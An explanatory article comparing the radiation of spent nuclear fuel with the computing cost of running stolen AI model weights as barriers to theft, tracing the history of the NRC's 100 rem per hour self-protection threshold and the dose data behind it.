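# Radiation from spent nuclear fuel and the computing cost of running stolen AI models as barriers to theft

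## Why a stolen thing can be hard to handle or use

An intrinsic barrier is an obstacle to theft or use that comes from the stolen thing itself rather than from the guards, locks or software around it. The radiation from spent nuclear fuel is one such barrier, because it can kill a person who stands near the fuel without shielding. Another is the large amount of specialised computing hardware needed to run a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), since a copy of the model's files produces nothing without it. Security rules have long allowed lighter guarding for fuel radioactive enough to endanger a thief, and some writers argue that the cost of running a frontier model makes a stolen copy less valuable.

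In both arguments, the owner of a thing that is hard for a thief to handle or use can spend less on keeping thieves out. Whether this is true depends on physical facts, such as how quickly a dose of radiation builds up and how much memory a model needs.

### Graded protection

Guarding nuclear material is expensive. Regulators sort the material into categories by type and quantity and require stronger guarding for the higher categories, a practice called graded protection. In the United States, graded protection covers special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, ranks this material by its potential for use in weapons. The NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* runs from Category I, which is of "high strategic significance" and has the strictest requirements,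 down to Category III.

For uranium the category also depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends thresholds to all states in its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), and the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints them. For material that has not been through a reactor they are:

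| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Two kilograms of plutonium require the same level of protection as five kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while uranium enriched to less than 10 percent never rises above Category III in any quantity. These thresholds rank material by what somebody could eventually build with it, not by how dangerous it is to touch. Radiation affects the category only for used fuel, some of which a state may move down one category while the fuel gives off more than 100 rad per hour at one metre.

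### Radiation and dose

Fresh reactor fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets inside metal rods. People may handle it without special shielding, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Radioactive Waste*. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium atoms split, releasing the energy that the plant turns into electricity and leaving behind lighter, radioactive atoms called fission products, such as caesium-137 and strontium-90. Other uranium atoms capture neutrons and turn into heavier elements, including plutonium. The fission products give off most of the heat and most of the penetrating radiation, much more than the plutonium does.

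A weapon-builder would want the plutonium in spent fuel, but it is the caesium and strontium in the same rods that make the fuel dangerous to approach. Half of the caesium and strontium decays in about 30 years, compared with about 24,000 years for half of the plutonium-239.

Gamma radiation matters most to a person standing nearby. It is similar to X-rays but more energetic, and it passes through skin and damages DNA in the internal organs. Immature and rapidly dividing cells are at highest risk, according to ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors for radiation emergencies. This is why the bone marrow and the lining of the gut fail early.

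Radiation doses are given in several units, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Units of radiation dose* sets out how they relate. A gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram, or 100 rad. The sievert and the older rem adjust that energy for the harm each type of radiation does, multiplying it by 20 for alpha particles and by 1 for gamma rays. One sievert is 100 rem. For gamma rays, 1 rad is roughly 1 rem, so a limit of 1 gray per hour is the same as 100 rem per hour. A dose of 4.5 gray kills about half the people who receive it without treatment, though it carries only enough energy to warm the body by about a thousandth of a degree.

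Dose is the total radiation a person absorbs, and dose rate is the amount absorbed per hour. At 100 rem per hour, a person reaches 450 rem in 4.5 hours. Younger fuel delivers that dose much faster. According to the NRC, a typical assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) still gives more than 10,000 rem per hour at its surface ten years after it leaves the reactor, enough to deliver 450 rem in less than three minutes. The rate drops with distance, so rules specify the distance at which it is measured, usually a metre or three feet. Durán, Garrett and Garrett (2010) estimate in *Used Fuel Storage Security* that even at three feet, fuel that has cooled for 15 years would deliver 450 rem in several minutes.

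The figure of 450 is less exact than it looks. The NRC's *Lethal dose (LD)* gives 400 to 450 rem, received over a very short period, as the dose that kills half of those exposed within 30 days. *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a brochure for physicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a wider range of 250 to 500 rad for the dose that kills half within 60 days. ORISE gives 350 to 400 rad for healthy young adults without treatment, and notes that antibiotics and supportive care raise the figure.

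Speed matters too, because the body repairs some of the damage while the exposure is still going on. Strom (2005), in *Dose-Rate Dependence of High-Dose Health Effects in Humans from Photon Radiation*, turned older work on this effect into an equation. With the dose rate *r* in rad per hour, and no medical care, it comes to:

half-lethal dose = 299 rad × (1 + 2.22 ÷ ∛*r*)

Dividing each dose by its rate gives the time a person would have:

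| Dose rate (rad per hour) | Half-lethal dose (rad) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 366 | 22 minutes |
| 100 | 443 | about 4 hours 26 minutes |
| 10 | 608 | about 2½ days |
| 1 | 965 | about 40 days |

The equation rests on clinical experience and a few anchor points, so its results are not reliable to three digits. It suggests that 450 rem is about right for a dose spread over an afternoon, though a little high for one received all at once. It also implies that when the dose rate falls tenfold, the time available grows more than tenfold. Strom checks the equation at low dose rates against a 1962 accident in Mexico, in which a family lived for months with a stray cobalt source in the house. Four of them died. The father absorbed between 984 and 1,717 rem over 106 days and was still alive 19 years later.

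A fatal dose of radiation takes time to act. At doses that kill about half of the people exposed, the CDC describes nausea and vomiting that start between an hour and two days after exposure, then one to six weeks in which the patient may look and feel well, then the infections and bleeding that kill. Above roughly 1,000 rad, the first symptoms come within a few hours and death within two weeks. Confusion and loss of consciousness within minutes occur at around 5,000 rad, with some symptoms from 2,000. A person who has just absorbed 450 rem may well feel nothing for the next hour, and it would take a dose several times larger to stop them from finishing a task within minutes.

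### Weights and inference

The main obstacle to using a stolen AI model is the computing power needed to run it. Copying the file does not harm the thief, whereas radiation from spent nuclear fuel can injure someone who handles it.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called parameters. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China compiled for lawmakers, defines these as learned values that determine how the model processes its inputs and generates its outputs. Weights are strictly only a subset of the parameters, but writers on security commonly use "model weights" for all of the learned numbers. RAND (2024), a research organisation's study of how to protect model weights, uses the term this way. Developers store the weights as files, which reach terabytes for frontier models, and an ordinary external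 drive can hold that much.

Running a trained model is called inference. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It passes those numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights at each step, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of repetitions, and a model that reasons at length before answering takes many more.

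Running a stolen model takes computing hardware as well as storage. The usual hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once, with high-bandwidth memory stacked close beside it to supply data quickly. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes. One data-centre GPU has at most a few hundred gigabytes of this memory, so the model has to be spread over a group of linked chips to run at a useful speed. Some designs, known as mixture of experts, use only the relevant part of the model for each input, which reduces the amount of calculation, but the chips still need quick access to the rest of the weights.

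Anyone who wants to use a copied model therefore faces two costs. The entry cost is the price of the minimum hardware that can run the model. The running cost grows with the number of tasks, the number of copies and the length of the model's reasoning. Neither includes the cost of training, which the owner has already paid. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and concludes that abusing the model is "eminently feasible" for an attacker who already has the weights. The price and the models are out of date, but the study still gives reason to doubt that stolen weights are worthless without the owner's data centre. According to the study, an attacker with the weights needs only computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture.

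### What a barrier can do

An intrinsic barrier can work before, during or after a theft. It can deter a thief who expects to die or to gain nothing, leave a thief physically unable to finish, or limit what a thief can do afterwards.

Radiation is credited with both deterring thieves and stopping them, but these require very different doses. Deterrence depends on what the thief knows and fears, so a dose that kills weeks later may be enough if the thief is unwilling to die. To stop a thief, the dose must incapacitate them before the theft is complete. Security rules use the term "self-protection" for both, applying it to nuclear material whose radiation is judged strong enough to deter or stop a thief.

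The computing power needed to run a stolen AI model can limit its use after the theft, but it doesn't prevent copying. The copy is just as good if the thief has no GPUs. Scarce hardware may also deter a thief who knows they couldn't run the model, but only because it limits use. RAND expects the large size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, but this is separate from the computing power needed to run the model.

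The need for computing power limits a thief less if the model is small. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries and organisations without GPUs use smaller versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These versions fit on conventional servers, so hardware hardly limits who can run them. The limit also has to last, because a thief without enough chips today can keep the file and wait. A missing fuel assembly leaves a gap in a storage pool and the police may recover it, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. RAND has already counted at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly.

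How useful such a barrier is to the people guarding against theft depends on what it does, whom it fails to stop, how fast it fades, and whether it justifies weaker protection. The answers to the first three questions don't easily settle the last. Radiation that deters nearly every thief is a real barrier, but it is a poor reason to remove the guards if the few thieves it doesn't deter are the ones the guards were there to stop.

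## The rule that fuel giving 100 rem per hour needs less protection

Since April 1969, the United States has allowed lighter guarding for nuclear material radioactive enough to endanger a thief. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated civilian nuclear sites before the NRC, included the allowance in its first rule on physical protection. It applied to material emitting more than 100 rem per hour at three feet, a dose rate known as the self-protection threshold. The threshold is still 100 rem per hour, although NRC staff told the agency's commissioners in 1979 that it no longer suited the thieves they were planning for, and in 2009 that one ten times higher could be reasonable.

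### What the test exempts

The test is in section 73.6(b) of the federal nuclear regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material*. Material passes if it is "not readily separable from other radioactive material" and gives more than 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at one metre from any accessible surface, without shielding. The separability condition prevents an owner from qualifying by storing fresh uranium next to a strong radiation source, which a thief could leave behind. The unshielded material must meet the dose rate on every side, so the thickness of a storage cask makes no difference.

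The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) still set the threshold at 100 rems per hour at three feet, while the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets it at 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at one metre. Three feet is slightly less than a metre, so the change made the test a little stricter. Around a small source, 100 rad per hour at one metre corresponds to about 120 rad per hour at three feet.

Material that passes is exempt from the NRC's fitness-for-duty programme, which includes drug and alcohol testing of staff, and from eight sections of the security rules. Most of those sections exist for what the NRC calls a formula quantity, the amount that puts material in Category I. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the formula:

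grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the total only if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. A site has a formula quantity when its total reaches 5,000 grams. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough.

One of the eight sections requires a security system that can defeat the design basis threat, which is the attack the NRC tells a site to prepare for. Others specify the guards, weapons, exercises and barriers needed, or cover transport, records and advance notice of shipments. *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (Borchardt, 2009), a paper to the commissioners from the NRC's executive director for operations, describes Category I security as a large, well-armed guard force with several layers of access control and vaults. For Category III, the NRC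 requires no on-site guard force, only detection, controlled access and a response from outside.

Without the exemption, spent fuel from power plants would need Category I protection. A typical assembly from a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, contains four to five kilograms of plutonium, according to Borchardt, which is at least twice the Category I threshold. The exemption lowers it to Category III. This change makes little practical difference while the fuel is in a plant's cooling pool, because the NRC requires strong protection against sabotage there, whatever the risk of theft.

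The test matters more at research reactors, which universities, companies and government laboratories use for experiments and training. Some of these reactors run on highly enriched uranium and have no power plant guard force nearby. Section 73.6 now exempts material at all research reactors from most of the Category I rules. Section 73.60 sets their requirements instead, and it includes the same radiation test. A research reactor with a formula quantity must take further measures beyond those for Category II unless its fuel gives more than 1 gray per hour. Borchardt reported in 2009 that every NRC-licensed research reactor with highly enriched fuel normally kept it at or above the threshold, and so counted as Category II.

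### The Energy Department and the IAEA

The US Energy Department, which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites and laboratories, sets its own security rules. Its table classifies material by form and concentration as well as type and quantity. The department calls the result attractiveness, roughly how useful the material would be to someone who wanted a weapon. Highly irradiated material is in the lowest of five attractiveness levels, whatever the amount.

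The two agencies can therefore classify the same material differently. Mixed oxide fuel, which blends plutonium with uranium, falls under Category I in the NRC's rules because of how much plutonium an assembly contains. Borchardt notes that the Energy Department's table would put it no higher than Category II because the plutonium is dilute. A finished assembly also weighs 500 to 600 kilograms, which makes it hard to carry off. Weight and dilution are intrinsic barriers too, and unlike radiation they don't decay. Other government agencies and outside groups had complained to the NRC that similar material got different security depending on who regulated it.

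The IAEA's 2011 recommendations use the same radiation level as the current American rule but allow a smaller reduction in protection. Fuel that was in Category I or II before irradiation can drop by only one category. For irradiated fuel of ordinary low enrichment, the IAEA recommends Category II, one step above the NRC's classification, though states may decide otherwise. Section 73.6 also lacks the IAEA's warning that a state expecting attackers who are willing to die should consider carefully whether to lower the category because of radiation at all.

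### The 1979 memo

By the late 1970s the NRC was preparing the Safeguards Upgrade Rule, which would set stricter requirements for sites and shipments with formula quantities. Staff briefed the commissioners on it on April 18, 1979. The commissioners then asked for a report on the 100 rem rule, covering its original basis, whether it was still valid, and which sites depended on it.

Denton, the director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, replied in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*, which traced the rule to its publication in April 1969. Discussions with several staff members indicated that the rule was based on deterrence, with no claim that the radiation would incapacitate anyone. Borchardt later added that the 100 rem per hour figure came from a draft health and safety standard on entry controls for areas of very high radiation. The Atomic Energy Commission had considered simple,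 covert thefts and concluded that this level would deter them. But entry control standards are written for employees, who have no reason to accept a dangerous dose.

In 1969, planners had in mind a lone thief and an unorganised theft that was, in Denton's words, "somewhat unsophisticated". Ten years later, the NRC was planning for a determined, violent and suitably equipped group. Denton doubted that 100 rem per hour would deter such a group, because each member would absorb less radiation than a lone thief, the group could be expected to have shielding, and its members might be dedicated enough not to care about the dose. The memo concluded that the figure was "no longer an appropriate self-protection criterion".

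A higher threshold could make up for shielding, or for a dose divided among several people. But fear of radiation won't deter a thief who doesn't care about the dose, so only a threshold high enough for the radiation to physically stop the thief would help.

Denton's memo judged spent fuel from power reactors, and high-level waste, to be self-protecting, because even a determined terrorist group would not have the shielded casks it would need to avoid serious incapacitation. Research reactor fuel generally gave less than 200 rem per hour at three feet, and often less than 100, and Denton doubted that it could incapacitate an attacker. The memo proposed no new number to separate the two kinds of fuel. The NRC was left with a threshold of 100 rem per hour, which was too low for research reactor fuel and irrelevant to power reactor fuel because that fuel far exceeded it.

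The memo's last part explains why a correction would have hurt research and test reactors. Twenty-three of them had licences for more than a formula quantity, and most of those were at universities. Until then the NRC's requirements for fixed sites had not applied to fuel in the core of such a reactor, or to irradiated fuel removed from it, however weak its radiation. The Safeguards Upgrade Rule would end that exclusion, so the reactors would have to pass the 100 rem test to be exempt. Denton called their ability to pass it "tenuous". Most would lose the exemption during a long shutdown, or if the NRC raised the threshold by any significant amount. Denton warned that the expense alone would force many of them out of operation.

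The commissioners had been told that the 100 rem per hour threshold was no longer adequate, and warned that a better one could end much of the country's research reactor work. The NRC amended section 73.6 that November and again in 1993, but kept the threshold both times. The warning about cost was a reasonable argument for going slowly, but it had no bearing on whether the radiation would deter a thief.

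### Running a reactor to keep its fuel hot

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, while nearly all the research reactors on a list the NRC received in 1978 ran at between 1 and 10 megawatts. At lower power, fewer atoms split, so the fuel becomes less radioactive. Many of the fission products also decay within days or weeks, so the dose rate drops quickly when the reactor stops. An operator whose fuel was near the threshold could raise the dose rate again by restarting the reactor.

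Denton warned that some reactors might run solely to keep the exemption. Reactor owners shared this concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of public comments on stricter requirements includes the complaint that some licensees would struggle to maintain 100 rem per hour, and that the level could encourage unnecessary operation to meet it. Many reactors lacked the power to reach that level, according to *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

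Guards cost money every day, and a few extra hours of operation might remove the need for them. This gave operators a reason to run a reactor just to make its fuel more radioactive, whereas the radiation had previously been a by-product of useful work.

The rule's sharp cutoff made this worse. Fuel at 101 rem per hour was exempt, but the same fuel could require full Category I protection once its dose rate fell to 99. Some commenters, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, wanted a phase-in period after a formula quantity lost its exemption. Others wanted the requirements for highly radioactive fuel reduced further, to Category III measures only.

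It was also hard to tell whether a given fuel element was above the threshold. Research reactors store and handle their fuel under water, which absorbs the radiation, so staff cannot simply hold a meter three feet away. In June 1978 the NRC asked the American Society for Testing and Materials, a standards body, for a reliable way to measure the dose rate while keeping staff exposure low. The society set up a task force under Thomas Williamson of the University of Virginia. Its members measured irradiated fuel in place and in air, and a member from Los Alamos calculated how long fuel would stay above the threshold after different patterns of operation.

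In a 1978 letter to the NRC for the University of Virginia, where he directed the reactor, Williamson also objected that the rule did not connect the dose rate with any quantity of material. It required the same 100 rem per hour from an element with a little uranium as from one with several times more. If the purpose was to incapacitate a person handling enough material for a weapon, he argued, the required dose rate should depend on how much uranium each element contained.

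The letter proposed a formula. It took five kilograms as the quantity, 1,000 rem as the incapacitating dose and half an hour as the exposure time. A dose of 1,000 rem in half an hour is a rate of 2,000 rem per hour. Spread over 5,000 grams, that comes to 0.4 rem per hour for each gram. An element with 250 grams would need exactly the old 100 rem per hour, a lighter one less and a heavier one more:

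| Uranium in one fuel element | Dose rate required by the Virginia formula |
|---|---|
| 123 g (the lightest on Williamson's list) | 49 rem per hour |
| 192 g (the heavier of Virginia's two types) | 77 rem per hour |
| 250 g | 100 rem per hour |
| 775 g (the heaviest on the list) | 310 rem per hour |

The objection is sound because, under the proposal, a formula quantity would give off the same total radiation whether it came in a few heavy elements or many light ones, which is closer to what the rule was meant to achieve. The proposal also suited the reactor Williamson ran, whose fuel could have passed with a quarter to a third less radiation. The heavier elements belonged to reactors that ran at higher power, so Williamson expected them to meet the stricter requirement.

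The formula's weak point is the 1,000 rem figure. Williamson supported it with medical texts that describe severe nausea and vomiting within a few hours, which is too late to stop a task that takes thirty minutes. With the CDC's figure of about 5,000 rem for collapse within minutes, the same formula requires 2 rem per hour for each gram, or 500 rem per hour for a 250-gram element. By Denton's account, research reactor fuel rarely came near that. Tying the dose rate to the quantity would have made the test more logical, but the fuel still would not have been able to stop anyone.

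The University of Virginia letter described another drawback of using radiation to protect fuel from theft. More radioactive fuel exposes the reactor's staff to more radiation, in normal operation and especially during work such as shipping used fuel. It would also make sabotage more harmful, because more radioactivity could be released. Williamson wanted the NRC to consider theft and sabotage together when it chose a threshold.

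### The 2009 staff paper

The 1979 requirements were still the basis of the NRC's rules on theft in September 2009, when Borchardt asked the commissioners for permission to replace the category system with one based on attractiveness, similar to the Energy Department's. Under the existing categories, five kilograms of highly enriched uranium counted the same whether it was a piece of metal or traces scattered through a railway wagon of contaminated soil. Site owners kept applying for exemptions, and the staff expected many more to apply if companies began to reprocess spent fuel.

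The self-protection threshold was a side issue in this paper, but the staff had looked at it again. Recent analysis indicated that a dose of 5,000 to 10,000 rem would incapacitate attackers within minutes. At 100 rem per hour, a person would have to stay at three feet for 50 hours to absorb 5,000 rem. Borchardt pointed out that an attacker would probably be much closer than three feet, where the dose rate is higher, and judged that it "could be reasonable" to raise the threshold tenfold, to 1,000 rem per hour at three feet. Even at that rate, absorbing 5,000 rem at three feet would take five hours, so the case for the higher threshold depends heavily on how close the attacker gets.

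The paper calls 100 rem per hour the "incapacitation" threshold, and one of its enclosures states that an attacker who tried to reach fuel above that level would be incapacitated. The Atomic Energy Commission had chosen the same level in 1969 to frighten a lone thief. Nobody had since found that the radiation was more harmful than expected, and the staff's own analysis in the same document found that an attacker would receive far less than an incapacitating dose at that rate.

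Borchardt did not ask the commissioners to review the threshold. Raising it could put a few research reactors in Category I, and the paper suggested a way to avoid this. Uranium makes up only part of a fuel assembly's weight, so a system that gave credit for dilution could move the fuel back to a lower category and prevent any increase in guarding. The paper cited the Atomic Energy Act, which directs the NRC to leave room for "widespread and diverse research and development". In a letter attached to the paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, similarly asked the NRC to consider the other aspects of attractiveness at the same time if it changed the self-protection criterion.

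A fair argument for this is that separating uranium from a large amount of other metal takes a thief real work, which the old categories did not account for. But the offset needs its own evidence, because separation does not become harder when radiation turns out to be a weaker barrier than the rule assumed. A system designed to keep the guarding unchanged could hide that weakness.

### The rulemakings of 2015 and 2026

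The NRC did go on to prepare new rules, and in June 2014 it published a draft regulatory basis, the document in which an agency explains why a new rule is needed before writing it. The NRC received 26 sets of comments from individuals, campaign groups and industry, and published the final version in April 2015 with *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2015). In *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, Harris and Rivers (2016) described the rule they and their NRC colleagues were drafting. It would give the same material equivalent protection at every kind of site and take account of the material's attractiveness, changes in the threat and the IAEA's 2011 recommendations.

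That work did not change the radiation test. The NRC has amended section 73.6 only once since 2015, in August 2021, and paragraph (b) still reads as it did in the 2014 edition. The requirements for Category II material also remained those of 1979. Studies after the attacks of September 11, 2001 found vulnerabilities that the old rules did not address. The NRC responded with orders to fuel facilities and letters confirming extra measures at research reactors, but it never developed additional measures specifically for Category II material.

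The next attempt followed a May 2025 order from President Trump, which told the NRC to revise its security rules for a different purpose, to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published its proposal on June 26, 2026 and took comments until July 27. It estimated net savings of $561 million to just over $1 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all for industry.

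The proposal does not change the threshold. It leaves the radiation tests in sections 73.6 and 73.60 unchanged. It rewrites the corresponding paragraph of section 73.67, which covers Category II and III material, but the test there is still a dose rate above 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at one metre, unshielded.

The changes would be to the guarding on either side of the threshold. For Category I sites, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would cut the required security exercises from four a year to at most three, which slightly reduces what an operator gains by being exempt. For Category II sites, it would replace most of the detailed instructions with required results, such as detecting an intruder promptly and delaying a bulk theft long enough for a response force to interrupt it. The NRC could also add or remove measures at individual sites.

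The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants Category II sites to be able to match their protection to the attractiveness of their material. Its approach is looser than in 2009, relying on site-by-site judgement without a new table of categories. This could help with the fuel that the 100 rem test handles badly, since a regulator could consider the actual dose rate, weight and dilution together. It could equally let a site argue for less protection because of radiation that would deter only a cautious thief. Sites that already comply with the current rules would not have to change anything.

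The proposal would let more sites that keep spent fuel in dry storage switch to a lighter set of rules, under which they would no longer have to protect against the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that the casks are robust and the sites have no working reactor, which reduces the harm a saboteur could do. That reasoning holds however weak the fuel's radiation becomes, but it concerns sabotage, while the 1969 rule was about theft.

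## Thieves who accept a fatal dose

The threshold of 100 rem per hour relies on deterrence, which has little effect on a thief who is willing to die. Denton's memo had raised this problem by 1979, and it became much harder to ignore after the attacks of September 11, 2001. How serious the problem is depends on the dose that would stop a person mid-task and the dose a thief would absorb.

### Lethal and incapacitating doses

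An incapacitating dose is far higher than one that kills within weeks, but security rules have sometimes used the lethal dose instead. According to Durán and colleagues, the Energy Department's guidance started from 350 rem, then the middle of the range thought to kill half of those exposed. Material counted as highly radioactive if it could deliver that dose within three hours, or about 117 rem per hour, which the department rounded to 100. The calculation did not account for whether a thief could keep working for those three hours.

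The evidence on people comes mostly from criticality accidents, in which nuclear material starts an uncontrolled chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation. Koelling and Barts, in *Special Nuclear Material Self-Protection Criteria Investigation*, their 1982 study for the NRC, reviewed five of them:

| Accident | Estimated dose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, August 1945 | 800 rad | The worker took the assembly apart, which stopped the reaction, and died 28 days later |
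| Los Alamos, May 1946 | 900 rad | The worker could still act, and died 9 days later |
| Vinča, Yugoslavia, October 1958 | 400 to 1,100 rad | All six workers could still act; the one with the highest dose died |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | 12,000 rad | It is unclear whether the worker collapsed at once; he died 36 hours later |
| Wood River Junction, United States, July 1964 | 10,000 rad | The worker fell, got up and ran 200 yards to another building, and died 49 hours later |

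Eight of these ten workers received between 400 and 1,100 rad. Three of the eight died, and none of them was immediately incapacitated. The 1945 worker did deliberate physical work after absorbing a fatal dose. These cases are good evidence that a dose can kill someone without immediately incapacitating them.

The two highest doses are weaker evidence. Los Alamos Science's *The Cecil Kelley Criticality Accident* (1995) gives a later estimate of 3,900 to 4,900 rad for the December 1958 accident, less than half the figure that Koelling and Barts used. The Wood River Junction worker stayed on his feet long enough to run 200 yards, but that takes about a minute, and he could have collapsed a few minutes later. A criticality accident also delivers its dose almost instantly and partly as neutrons, while a thief near spent fuel would absorb mainly gamma rays over a longer period. So the accidents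 don't show the dose at which incapacitation begins.

To estimate what dose would stop a thief willing to die, Koelling and Barts used military research. Planners working on the neutron bomb wanted to know how much radiation would stop a tank crew, and the US government had tested this on mammals. A dose of 8,000 rad would incapacitate a person within five minutes and until death a day or two later. A dose of 3,000 rad would also incapacitate someone within five minutes, but the victim might partly recover within half an hour, before dying four to six days later. A thief who recovered could perhaps still complete the theft.

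In 2005 Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied incapacitation by radiation from spent research reactor fuel. Durán and colleagues report that the Oak Ridge team concluded that a dose of 2,500 rad or more incapacitates everyone within minutes. The CDC and several older authors give a figure twice as high, about 5,000 rad. Some of the difference is probably due to definitions, since a first collapse takes less radiation than a lasting one.

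The table gives the time that a person would have to spend at the measuring distance to absorb each dose, counting a rad as a rem:

| Dose | Likely effect | At 100 rem per hour | At 1,000 rem per hour | At 10,000 rem per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rem | Nausea in a minority of people | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 450 rem | Death of about half, within weeks | 4½ hours | 27 minutes | 2 minutes 42 seconds |
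| 2,500 rem | Incapacitation, on the Oak Ridge figure | 25 hours | 2½ hours | 15 minutes |
| 5,000 rem | Incapacitation, on the older figure | 50 hours | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 8,000 rem | Incapacitation until death | 80 hours | 8 hours | 48 minutes |

By the Oak Ridge figure, an incapacitating dose is five to six times a lethal one. At 100 rem per hour, a thief who has already absorbed a lethal dose could keep working for another 20 hours. At 10,000 rem per hour, the thief would have about 12 minutes, which might not be enough time to finish.

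Coates and colleagues put the level that significantly affects a thief's performance at 10,000 rad per hour at one metre. They described even this as "limited self-protection (in the range of minutes)". Dalnoki-Veress (2009), in *Improving RR Security*, a presentation on research reactors, gives the condition behind the figure:

ε(*T*) × *T* < *S*

Here *T* is the time the thief spends near the fuel, ε(*T*) is how efficiently the thief works after that time, and *S* is the time the task would take a healthy person. The fuel is self-protecting if the thief weakens too fast to finish the task.

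The example assumes that 2,500 rad is incapacitating and that the task takes ten minutes. Delivering that dose in ten minutes would require 15,000 rad per hour, 50% more than the Oak Ridge level of 10,000. The Oak Ridge level makes sense if the thief slows down well before collapsing. But a thief who kept working at full speed for ten minutes at that level would absorb about 1,700 rad, which is certainly fatal but might not be enough to prevent the theft.

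### The dose from fuel at the threshold

Koelling and Barts estimated the total dose a thief would receive while stealing a formula quantity of uranium from a research reactor whose fuel barely met the 100 rem per hour test. The most likely total was 50 to 100 rem. Other assumptions gave tens to hundreds of rem, and an unfavourable combination of assumptions could raise the total to around 1,000 rem.

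According to the study's medical table, doses of 50 rem or less have no obvious effects except perhaps minor changes in the blood. Between 80 and 120 rem, 5 to 10 percent of people have nausea and vomiting for a day, and nobody is seriously disabled. A thief who stole fuel at the rule's threshold would therefore probably survive. This is a bigger problem for the rule than the usual objection that some attackers are willing to die.

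Koelling and Barts then considered higher thresholds. The total dose rises in proportion to the dose rate, so fuel ten times as radioactive would give a thief 500 to 1,000 rem. That could well be fatal, but the accidents show that it would not stop anyone quickly. Koelling and Barts concluded that incapacitating a thief would take about 10,000 rem per hour at three feet, a hundred times the existing threshold.

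Hardly any research reactor fuel comes close to the dose rate needed to incapacitate a thief. Two reactors had a power of 2 megawatts, and only six others in their class were more powerful. The highest dose rate that staff at the two regularly measured was about 2,000 rem per hour, a month after shutdown, and it dropped below 1,000 a month later. Even at 2,000 rem per hour, a thief would need an hour and a quarter to absorb 2,500 rem. Koelling and Barts concluded that a rule for research reactors could not rely on incapacitation and would have to rely on deterrence or detection. They also wrote that the 100 rem figure itself had "no justifiable physical basis".

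The manuscript was finished in December 1980. In September 1981 the NRC published a proposed rule for research reactors, in which it found the 100 rem per hour level appropriate. Two commissioners, Gilinsky and Bradford, published a minority opinion.

### Other ways to set a dose test

Koelling and Barts set out five possible rules. The first would have replaced the dose rate with a total dose. A site would be exempt if it could show that a thief removing a given quantity of fuel would absorb at least a specified amount. The total dose is closer to what matters, and using it would let a site count features of its building that slow a thief down. But somebody would still have to choose the dose. They mentioned options ranging from about 1 rem, enough to set off an alarm, to 10,000 rem, which research reactor fuel could hardly ever deliver.

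NRC staff soon proposed a total-dose threshold of 2,000 rem. Dircks (1982), in *Physical Protection Requirements for Nonpower Reactor Licensees Possessing Formula Quantities of SSNM*, asked the commissioners to let a research reactor drop to Category III if a thief could be expected to absorb at least that much. The paper described this dose as certainly fatal and "incapacitating within a short period". That dose is a fifth of the 10,000 rem that Koelling and Barts thought a total dose would have to approach, and somewhat below the later Oak Ridge figure.

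The proposal also had a timing problem, because a thief who receives 2,000 rem over the whole theft reaches that dose only at the end. Incapacitating the thief well before then would require a considerably higher total. Few sites could have used the exemption anyway, because scaling up the Los Alamos estimate suggests that a total of 2,000 rem would need fuel with a dose rate of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 rem per hour.

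Another option was to keep the 100 rem test but adjust it for the amount and enrichment of the uranium in each fuel element. Like the University of Virginia formula, this would have corrected the rule's failure to consider quantity. The required dose rate in rem per hour was:

0.57 × *m* × *E*²

where *m* is the grams of uranium-235 in the element and *E* is the enrichment as a fraction. An element with 165 grams at 93 percent enrichment would need 81 rem per hour. Across the twelve reactors that Koelling and Barts examined, the requirement ranged from 69 to 384, and it went up for most of them. The formula treats sites more consistently, but it is scaled to the old 100 rem figure. The thief's most likely dose would still be 50 to 100 rem.

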